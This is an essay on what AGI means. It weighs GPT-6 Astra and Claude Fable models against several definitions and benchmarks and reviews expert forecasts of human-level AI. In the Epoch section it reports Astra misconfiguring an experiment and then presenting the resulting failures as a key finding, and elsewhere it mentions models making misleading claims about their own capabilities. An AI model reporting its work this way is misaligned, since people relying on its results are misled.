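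Counting actions makes it easy to compare machines with people, but it leaves out other resources. A system can think for an hour between moves, at great expense, without lowering its score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on these puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. The count also excludes training, so a company could train its system on millions of similar environments beforehand.

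*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a more basic doubt. The everyday idea of intelligence seems to cover more than quick learning, though quick learning is surely a sign of it. An old doctor who learns new software slowly may still be the best person to diagnose a strange illness. Chollet could reply that the doctor's judgement is skill, the product of earlier intelligence, but most people would call it intelligence. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that mastering it would not prove AGI. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in 2026, depending on the set-up.

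### Profiles of human abilities

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define levels of AGI using separate scales for breadth and performance, so the levels don't rely on a single kind of task. They judge a system by what it can do rather than how it does it, and it must be able to learn new skills and ask for help when it needs it. They also want tests to use tasks that people value in real life, even when these are harder to mark.

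But they did not supply the tests. A "competent AGI" must match at least the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, so its grade depends on which tasks are listed. A list with fifty kinds of essay and five kinds of planning would favour systems that write well. A system that meets the standard on 51 tasks out of 100 would also get the same grade as one that meets it on 99.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores an AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and finding which results tend to go together.

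| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

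The separate scores are more useful than the total. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, such as a user's preferences or a story from last week. A system with full marks for everything else would reach 90%, which sounds close to human, but like a person with severe amnesia, it could not learn a job from one day to the next. If the total were the lowest of the ten scores instead of their sum, both models would have scored zero overall, and the underlying psychology gives no basis for choosing between the two methods.

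The list may not suit machines either, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in a program. Davis makes this objection to human tests in general. Some of the sample questions are also hard for the well-educated adults who serve as the standard. Many of them don't know the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule or the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Hendrycks and his co-authors leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and say that their score does not directly predict how many jobs a system could take over.

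Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that neither this test nor Chollet's covers the full breadth of human thought or compares machines with people carefully enough. They divide thought into ten faculties, including attention, social understanding and metacognition (knowing what one knows). They plan to give the same private tasks to machines and a large sample of adults, then report the percentage of adults each machine beats in each faculty. A system below the median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some everyday tasks.

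Reporting a profile of abilities avoids the problems with a single total score, but so far it is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three imaginary systems, and say that learning, attention, metacognition and social understanding lack good tests. They also recognise that a score depends on the tools a model can use. They would test the whole system, including its tools, although they admit that this is like deciding a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator.

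### Moving the bar

When people cannot agree on a test of intelligence, they may be tempted to change the standard after seeing the result. The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. Chess is the best-known case. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976 I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of a machine far more intelligent than people. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, many people decided that playing chess well required only calculation.

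They were partly right to change their minds. Before there were chess programs, everyone who played well could also hold a conversation and cook dinner, so skill at chess was a fair sign of wider ability. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess well without those other abilities. Newell and his colleagues had written that there might be a trick to chess, as different from human thought as a wheel is from a leg, though they saw no sign of one. MIRI makes a similar point about driverless cars. A researcher in the 1960s might have taken them as proof of AGI, but Google's engineers made the problem much easier by first mapping almost every road in great detail.

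The AI effect becomes a fault when critics dismiss each success without saying what would satisfy them. No evidence can then count against their position, and "intelligence" comes to mean whatever machines can't do yet.

The opposite fault is to lower the standard and declare success. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) notes that people largely agreed about what the model did but argued about whether it counted. Three years later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went further and said that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither statement included a definition, a test or a threshold.

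People can guard against both faults by choosing the test in advance. Gary Marcus, a critic of the claim, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage published ten tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of a system's generality. The tasks may be badly chosen, but neither man can change them unnoticed after seeing the results.

### What vagueness does

Whether an AI system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that AI was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He judged it against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only if AGI meant good performance on tasks. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the psychological approach of Hendrycks and his co-authors, and Chollet's definition based on efficiency. He could not tell whether it held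 under the economic definitions, because he had no evidence that the systems were replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself, so another person might disagree with some of the results, but it is hard to see how all these definitions could give the same answer.

Vague words also make forecasts hard to check. Armstrong and Sotala cite a prediction that AI would reach an "Omega point" in 2040. A reader has to study the paper to find out what would and, more importantly, wouldn't count as an Omega point. Kurzweil's forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 can at least be shown to be wrong, although people could still argue about how long the conversation should last and who should judge it.

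When a contract or law uses a vague term like AGI, whoever interprets the term gains power. If a company's rights or duties change when AGI arrives, someone has to decide when that is. Aguilera Briones compares a developer's own definition to a safety standard written by the company it regulates. The standard may be good, but outsiders have reason to check it. He recommends asking who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. Defining AGI by a profit threshold avoids much of the argument about interpretation, but it measures profit instead of intelligence.

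Legg and Veness thought that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build generally intelligent machines could not reliably measure their progress. When researchers lack a reliable measure, they tend to work towards whatever test is available, and a test that is easy to mark may have little to do with general intelligence.

Several company leaders have tried to drop the term AGI. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* collected their remarks. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super useful term", and OpenAI began talking about building an AI that could do research by itself. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he had "always disliked" the term, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, called it "outdated". Marc Benioff of Salesforce described it as marketing "hypnosis". Satya Nadella of Microsoft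 said that companies announcing AGI for themselves were just "benchmark hacking".

The companies may have been retreating because the word, though evidently still useful for announcements, no longer helped their engineers, who need to know whether a model can run an experiment or fix a bug. That explanation is simpler than Gizmodo's, which was that language models could not reach the goal. Gizmodo's explanation also looks weak after September 2026, when OpenAI's president said that they probably had.

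### Is the term empty?

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry, call "AGI" a "vague signifier" whose definitions mostly suit the financial interests or beliefs of the people who offer them. They argue that the term still has real effects, because it makes a program that predicts words sound like a solution to homelessness or climate change. In their view, promises of AGI helped to justify the Stargate data-centre project and a proposal, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025, to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

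MIRI argues that people often do useful work before they have a precise definition. Mathematicians used numbers for centuries before anyone defined "number" exactly, and engineers built self-driving cars without settling how much a driver could help. Adams and colleagues likewise thought that a rough common goal would help researchers compare results and work together.

Hanna and Bender are right about how people use the term. A company can raise money to build "AGI", meaning a machine that could do anyone's job, and later announce that it has succeeded because its chatbot can discuss any subject. But the term still has a meaning despite this misuse. Almost everyone agrees that a pocket calculator, XCON and Deep Blue are not AGI, and nearly everyone would accept that a machine that could learn any desk job as quickly and as well as a capable adult is. People disagree about the systems in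 between, which are brilliant at some things and poor at others. The vagueness did little harm when no machine came close, but it matters much more now that people want a verdict on systems in that range.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same facts. Aguilera Briones compares intelligence to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. These words praise as well as describe, so people who agree about every detail of a painting can still argue about whether it is art. Similarly, calling a machine intelligent is partly a judgement about which abilities deserve respect. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* concludes that the field should give up that goal. A smaller remedy is to replace the word "intelligence" when a decision depends on it, and state instead which tasks a system can do,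 how reliably, at what cost and compared with whom.

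## Are the AI systems of 2026 generally intelligent?

The best AI systems of 2026 meet some definitions of AGI and fail others, because their abilities are broad but uneven. A single model can prove theorems, write software and comment on a contract. These systems outperform almost everyone at problems whose answers a computer can check, but they still fall short of a competent employee on open-ended work.

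### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he thought it particularly important that Astra could operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets faster than a person. Four days later Jensen Huang wrote that AGI had arrived. Neither man was neutral, since Huang's company, Nvidia, is a major partner of OpenAI.

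Neither of them named a test that Astra had passed. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman agreed with his interviewer that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

On September 10, AGI Society, which is linked to the yearly AGI conference, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game to the ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage. Astra did well on some of them, but nobody had tried it on many others. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems, since one model's proof of a theorem does not show whether another model could have proved it.

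Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that Astra had not achieved AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to withhold judgement, but it weakens her own conclusion as much as the opposite one. It is more useful to compare what the systems can do with each definition.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman drew attention to Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software that surrounds a model and controls its tools and memory.

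ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. With it, Astra can carry notes from one move to the next but loses the reasoning behind them. The provider's harness uses features that OpenAI built for its models, which keep the reasoning between requests and condense the history when it grows too long. With this harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including no reasoning. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

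The 99.9% is the fairer comparison with a person, because the harness used for it let Astra keep its train of thought between moves, as people do. The Next Web attributes that score to the harness rather than the model. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it, which Astra did not do.

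Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a broader complaint that Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimised prompts. This doesn't explain the ARC-AGI-3 result well, because the two memory settings are not specific to these games, and OpenAI had described the same settings in July, when it tried them on an older model (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Even Astra's lower score was a large advance on the spring results, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*).

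Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions taken by the players who finished each level. With its reasoning kept, Astra needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It reduced each game to a compact list of rules and coordinates, then planned its moves in a shorthand it had made up.

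ARC Prize had said from the start that solving the games would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test a small part of that ability. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each has a fixed goal. When a manager asks for "something better for the Leeds client", by contrast, part of the task is finding out what the client wants.

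### Mathematics and office work

The same contrast appears in the scores that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives for the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Kind of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics with definite answers | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using ordinary computer programs, with credit for partial success | 65.7% | 72.6% |
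| Agents' Last Exam | Work on a computer | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical jobs done by typed commands | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Office tasks in simulated companies | 18.1% | 41.4% |

It seems odd that a model could solve nearly every problem in a set written to challenge professional mathematicians, yet fail at more than half of a list of office chores. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, each chore starts a small simulated company with its own customer records, inboxes and spreadsheets, and gives the agent a request that a real employee might get. The grading program checks only the data the agent leaves behind, not what it writes back. An agent that reports updating a customer's address, but has changed the wrong customer's, therefore gets no credit for the report. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the best score on the human-resources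 tasks, at 43%.

A mathematics problem usually states everything the solver needs, whereas an office request leaves out a lot that a colleague would know or look up. Office tasks also involve more small steps that can go wrong. Still, percentages from different tests are hard to compare, because each test's makers choose its difficulty. A score of 41% is below human level only if people would score higher, and these figures don't include a human score.

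Models from different companies have different strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index and also calculates separate indexes for particular subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index soon after its release. On the software engineering index, it scored 164, below the 167 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

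### The theorems of autumn 2026

AI systems also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, though only some of this work was Astra's. When OpenAI released Astra, it announced that the model had helped show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186. The best figure had been 246 for over a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. Astra also improved a result about unusually large gaps between primes, including a term that nobody had improved in more than 80 years.

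Days later OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. AGI Society notes that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof. Astra put the proof into a form that a computer could check, and verified it.

In October OpenAI released an AI proof that the quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, is well defined. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version in November, but *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that the company had still not released the 1,147-page written proof. AI also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of Riemann's conjecture, that autumn. Unusually, human experts had managed to understand this proof, according to *AI Proved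 the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, by Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude, followed on November 20. The hypothesis puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the search, starting in a simpler area of mathematics and moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end of the argument. The proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, two organisations that look after Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof.

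Nobody can yet read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the ordinary way. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The theorem is true, but mathematicians have gained less understanding from the proof than they would expect from a good one. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths) recounts that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear about it.

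These results show extraordinary ability in one subject. Deep Blue showed that too, so the results don't establish breadth. Unlike Deep Blue, however, Claude is a general language model that people also use for letters and spreadsheets. Claude did not solve the Riemann hypothesis alone. A mathematician chose the problem and steered the work, and it is hard to say how far the model would have got without him.

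### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested whether such models could do its own staff's jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch graded the results against a list of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

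The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of these requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that this does not put them 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. When Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, included so much information that the chart was hard to read, although it had many good examples to follow.

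Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

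Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the gap between the two leading systems, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They were roughly tied on Epoch's main index, where Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

The test is small and covers one employer, whose researchers are more specialised than the "well-educated adult" in Hendrycks's definition of AGI. Its design also makes complete failure more likely. Before the October results, Epoch removed a task that involved making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch drops tasks once the models can do them, the models will keep failing the remaining ones even as they take over more of the job.

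Results on freelance work are similar and cover a wider range of jobs. The Remote Labor Index consists of real projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects in July 2026, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out. Fable 5 is older than Astra, so newer models may already score higher, but they would have to more than triple its score to match professionals on most of the projects.

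Even a high score would not settle the matter. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are fairly well defined and self-contained. A real job also includes working out which projects are worth doing and dealing with whatever goes wrong between them.

### What critics say is missing

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, confidently predicted to Information Age that Astra would fail at something trivial that an eight-year-old can do. He is right if physical tasks count, since robots are still unreliable at ordinary housework. Yann LeCun has long argued that the problem is more fundamental, because text is too poor a source for learning how the physical world behaves. The usual reply is that most definitions of AGI leave out physical skill. That is fair if the aim is to measure thought,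 but a company that needs a roof repaired needs physical skill too, and many jobs require both.

Lasting learning is a more serious gap for desk work. In his article on Astra, Musser points out that present models lack both this ability and the creative spark that Goertzel finds missing. A new employee who gets the same correction three times will usually change how they work, while a model's weights stay the same until its developer trains it again. As a partial substitute, OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, lets Astra keep notes during a long job and search earlier parts of the job. Notes preserve facts and instructions well but, like a colleague's handover document, are a clumsy way to pass on judgement. In Epoch's October test, the models were weaker at picking up a pattern from examples than at coding or data analysis, even when given all the examples.

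Critics such as Bach and Chollet also say that the models learn inefficiently, and Bach objects to the computing power they use on even the simplest question. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in learning new games from few actions, but the newest results show that they have lost it to Astra. Astra learned that quickly only after training on an enormous amount of text, however. The complaint about learning therefore still applies to how developers train a model, but much less to how the finished model handles a new problem, at least a small and well-defined one.

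Originality is the hardest to judge because the evidence is mixed. A model that contributes a crucial step to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has done something new. But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether recent models could invent a better way to train AI, and the results were poor. They compared the models' ideas with a method that people had recently published and the models had never seen, in which an AI system teaches itself from its mistakes. The models' best efforts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

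This early result is based on a single invention, and few human researchers could match a particular breakthrough on demand, but it fits the rest of the evidence. In mathematics a computer can check each step, so a model can try many unlikely ideas and easily discard the bad ones. Experiments in machine learning are slow and expensive, so a researcher needs good taste to decide which ones to run. AI systems can produce new ideas, but they seem much better at it where they can find out quickly whether an idea works.

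Gary Marcus has complained for years that language models are unreliable, and he answered Huang by pointing to the ten tasks he had set with Brundage. They include following the plot of a film the system has never seen, writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer prize and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Astra came close to the last task with the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI's models also now make fewer misleading claims about their capabilities. In one of the company's own tests, Astra made such claims 4.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

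Marcus still has a strong case on long professional tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design, and the best scored 12%. They wrote the test to be difficult for the strongest models, so the score is a poor measure of everyday usefulness. The Epoch results are more informative because they compare the models with what employers already expect from people. A worker who mistakes an error in their own experiment for a discovery needs someone to check everything they do, even if the rest is brilliant.

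### Which definitions do the systems meet?

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". The evidence fits the term "jagged AGI". Brockman and Huang were right if AGI means a system that can attempt almost any intellectual task and do some of them better than nearly anyone, but wrong under OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Nobody has carried out the tests needed to judge the claim by several other definitions.

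| Definition or test | Standing in late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Able to attempt almost any task put into words (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | Language models could already do this in 2023 |
| Passing for human in conversation (Turing) | Met in short versions | Earlier models passed, though AGI Society found no such test of Astra |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Met only for small games | Astra beat the human baseline with its reasoning kept, but the games cover few skills |
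| Matching the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks (Morris and colleagues) | Untested | There is no agreed list of tasks |
| Full marks on ten human abilities (Hendrycks and co-authors) | Failed when last measured | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with nothing for storing long-term memories |
| At least the median adult in each of ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Untested | Some of the faculties still lack good tests |
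| Reward across all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | Untested | Nobody can calculate the score |
| Eight of ten set tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Unproven | Astra has evidence for some of the tasks, but not for eight |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Failed | Models fell short of Epoch's staff and of most freelance professionals |
| Learning to do any ordinary human job (Nilsson) | Failed | Many of the jobs need physical skill |

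## How soon do researchers and forecasters expect human-level AI?

Forecasts published in 2026 put human-level AI anywhere from 2027 to the second half of the century. The early dates come mostly from people who build AI or follow it closely, and the late ones from broader panels. These groups disagree about how fast AI is improving and set very different standards for human-level AI.

### The newest expert panel

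The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers they submitted between April 20 and May 11, 2026.

The institute's definition of AGI is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a system on the market must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the professional.

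The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI comes this century, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These overall figures are rough because they combine the medians of two separate answers.

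The institute's exact question was when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI existed. This question will eventually have a clear answer, but respondents have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the progress of AI. A similar question caused confusion in 2025, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would describe progress by the end of 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, and then reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 20% of the panel to call it rapid.

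The panel answered before Astra and the theorems of autumn 2026, so its next answers may be different. But its experts' views had changed little over the previous nine months. On a ten-level scale of how important AI will be by 2040, where level 8 is comparable to electricity, the average among experts who answered both times rose only from 7.86 to 8.06.

### How wording moves the date

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey*, the researchers collectively saw a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys.

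AI Impacts also asked when every *occupation* would be fully automatable. In 2023 the researchers' answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for tasks, even though an occupation is made up of tasks and the two dates should be close. The survey had first asked the group answering about occupations to think about particular jobs, including one that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem harder.

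A gap that large makes the exact dates hard to trust. Changes between surveys with the same wording are better evidence, and the answer for occupations also moved earlier, from the 2022 survey's date of 2164. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that researchers who are optimistic about their field may be more likely to respond. AI Impacts checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates.

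### What the AAAI survey asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the field's main scientific society. For a report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) surveyed its members and others in its community and received 475 responses. About two-thirds came from academics and a fifth from students. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely.

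AAAI asked about only one route to AGI and gave no deadline, so a researcher who expected a new idea to produce AGI by 2032 could also have answered "very unlikely". The figure therefore doesn't show that experts think AGI is unrealistic, though people often cite it as evidence of that. Press accounts blurred the distinction. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that the field was pursuing AGI "the wrong way". The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed the result to language models, although the question covered all current approaches.

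It is hard to say whether the 76% were right. Developers have since used far more computing power, but they have also changed how they use it, mainly by training models on problems with checkable answers. If that counts as scaling up current approaches, many respondents probably underestimated how much scaling would achieve. If they meant increasing size alone, nobody has tried that. Anyone who had the Forecasting Research Institute's definition in mind can still say that the approach has not produced AGI.

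*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* also reports that 77% of the survey's respondents preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly, though this reflects their priorities rather than when they expect AGI.

### Too slow on tests, too fast on jobs

Some recent forecasts overestimated AI progress, and others underestimated it. Many of the examples below come from Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and from *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades well-known predictions.

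| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Gold-medal standard in July 2025 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | Done in 2026 |
| Benjamin Todd, 2025 | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
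| Superforecasters, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI outperforms radiologists within five years | Too fast |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Too fast |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Too fast, in the Ledger's judgement |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Too fast, though Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026 |

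*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that the median early forecast of FrontierMath scores for the end of 2025 was already out of date by the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model scored 24%.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often predicted a pace between the new trend and the old one. He also misread how scores grow. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4% in a year, the natural next step from 10% is to double to 20%, but he had been thinking of something more like 12%.

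Todd concludes that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen. But only one of the five settled predictions in the Ledger came true. Neither collection is a fair sample, because Todd mostly scores numerical forecasts about tests and revenue, while the Ledger picks "the loudest" predictions.

Forecasters seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at problems with definite answers and overestimated how quickly it would become able to do whole jobs. Revenue is an exception, because companies have paid for AI sooner than most forecasters expected. But Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Most definitions of AGI are closer to a whole job than to an exam, so AI's unexpectedly fast recent progress in mathematics is weaker evidence for early AGI than it seems.

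Participants in a forecasting survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their median date for machines that beat people at every cognitive task was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the survey was meant to track a view of the future in which AI takes over AI research, so it probably attracted people who already expected fast progress. Their fairly good one-year forecasts are modest evidence in favour of their longer ones.

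### How the AI 2027 dates moved

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 with former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was a year later.

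| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| When writing began | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier |

An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. It would probably come before AGI, so the last three dates aren't directly comparable to the first three.

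In January 2026 several news articles reported that the authors had pushed their dates back. The authors replied that the changes had been gradual and gave a history of their estimates, which Longterm Wiki preserves. They also changed the online version of their forecasting model to start with Kokotajlo's assumptions instead of Lifland's, because readers had been confusing the two.

The forecast dates then moved earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI agents had improved at coding faster than they expected. In August, they shortened their estimates slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Todd reports that, by their estimate, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

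Forecasters should change their dates when the evidence changes, though critics sometimes treat such revisions as a sign of bad forecasting. The uncertainty of these forecasts is a better reason for caution. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2195.

### The case for a short wait

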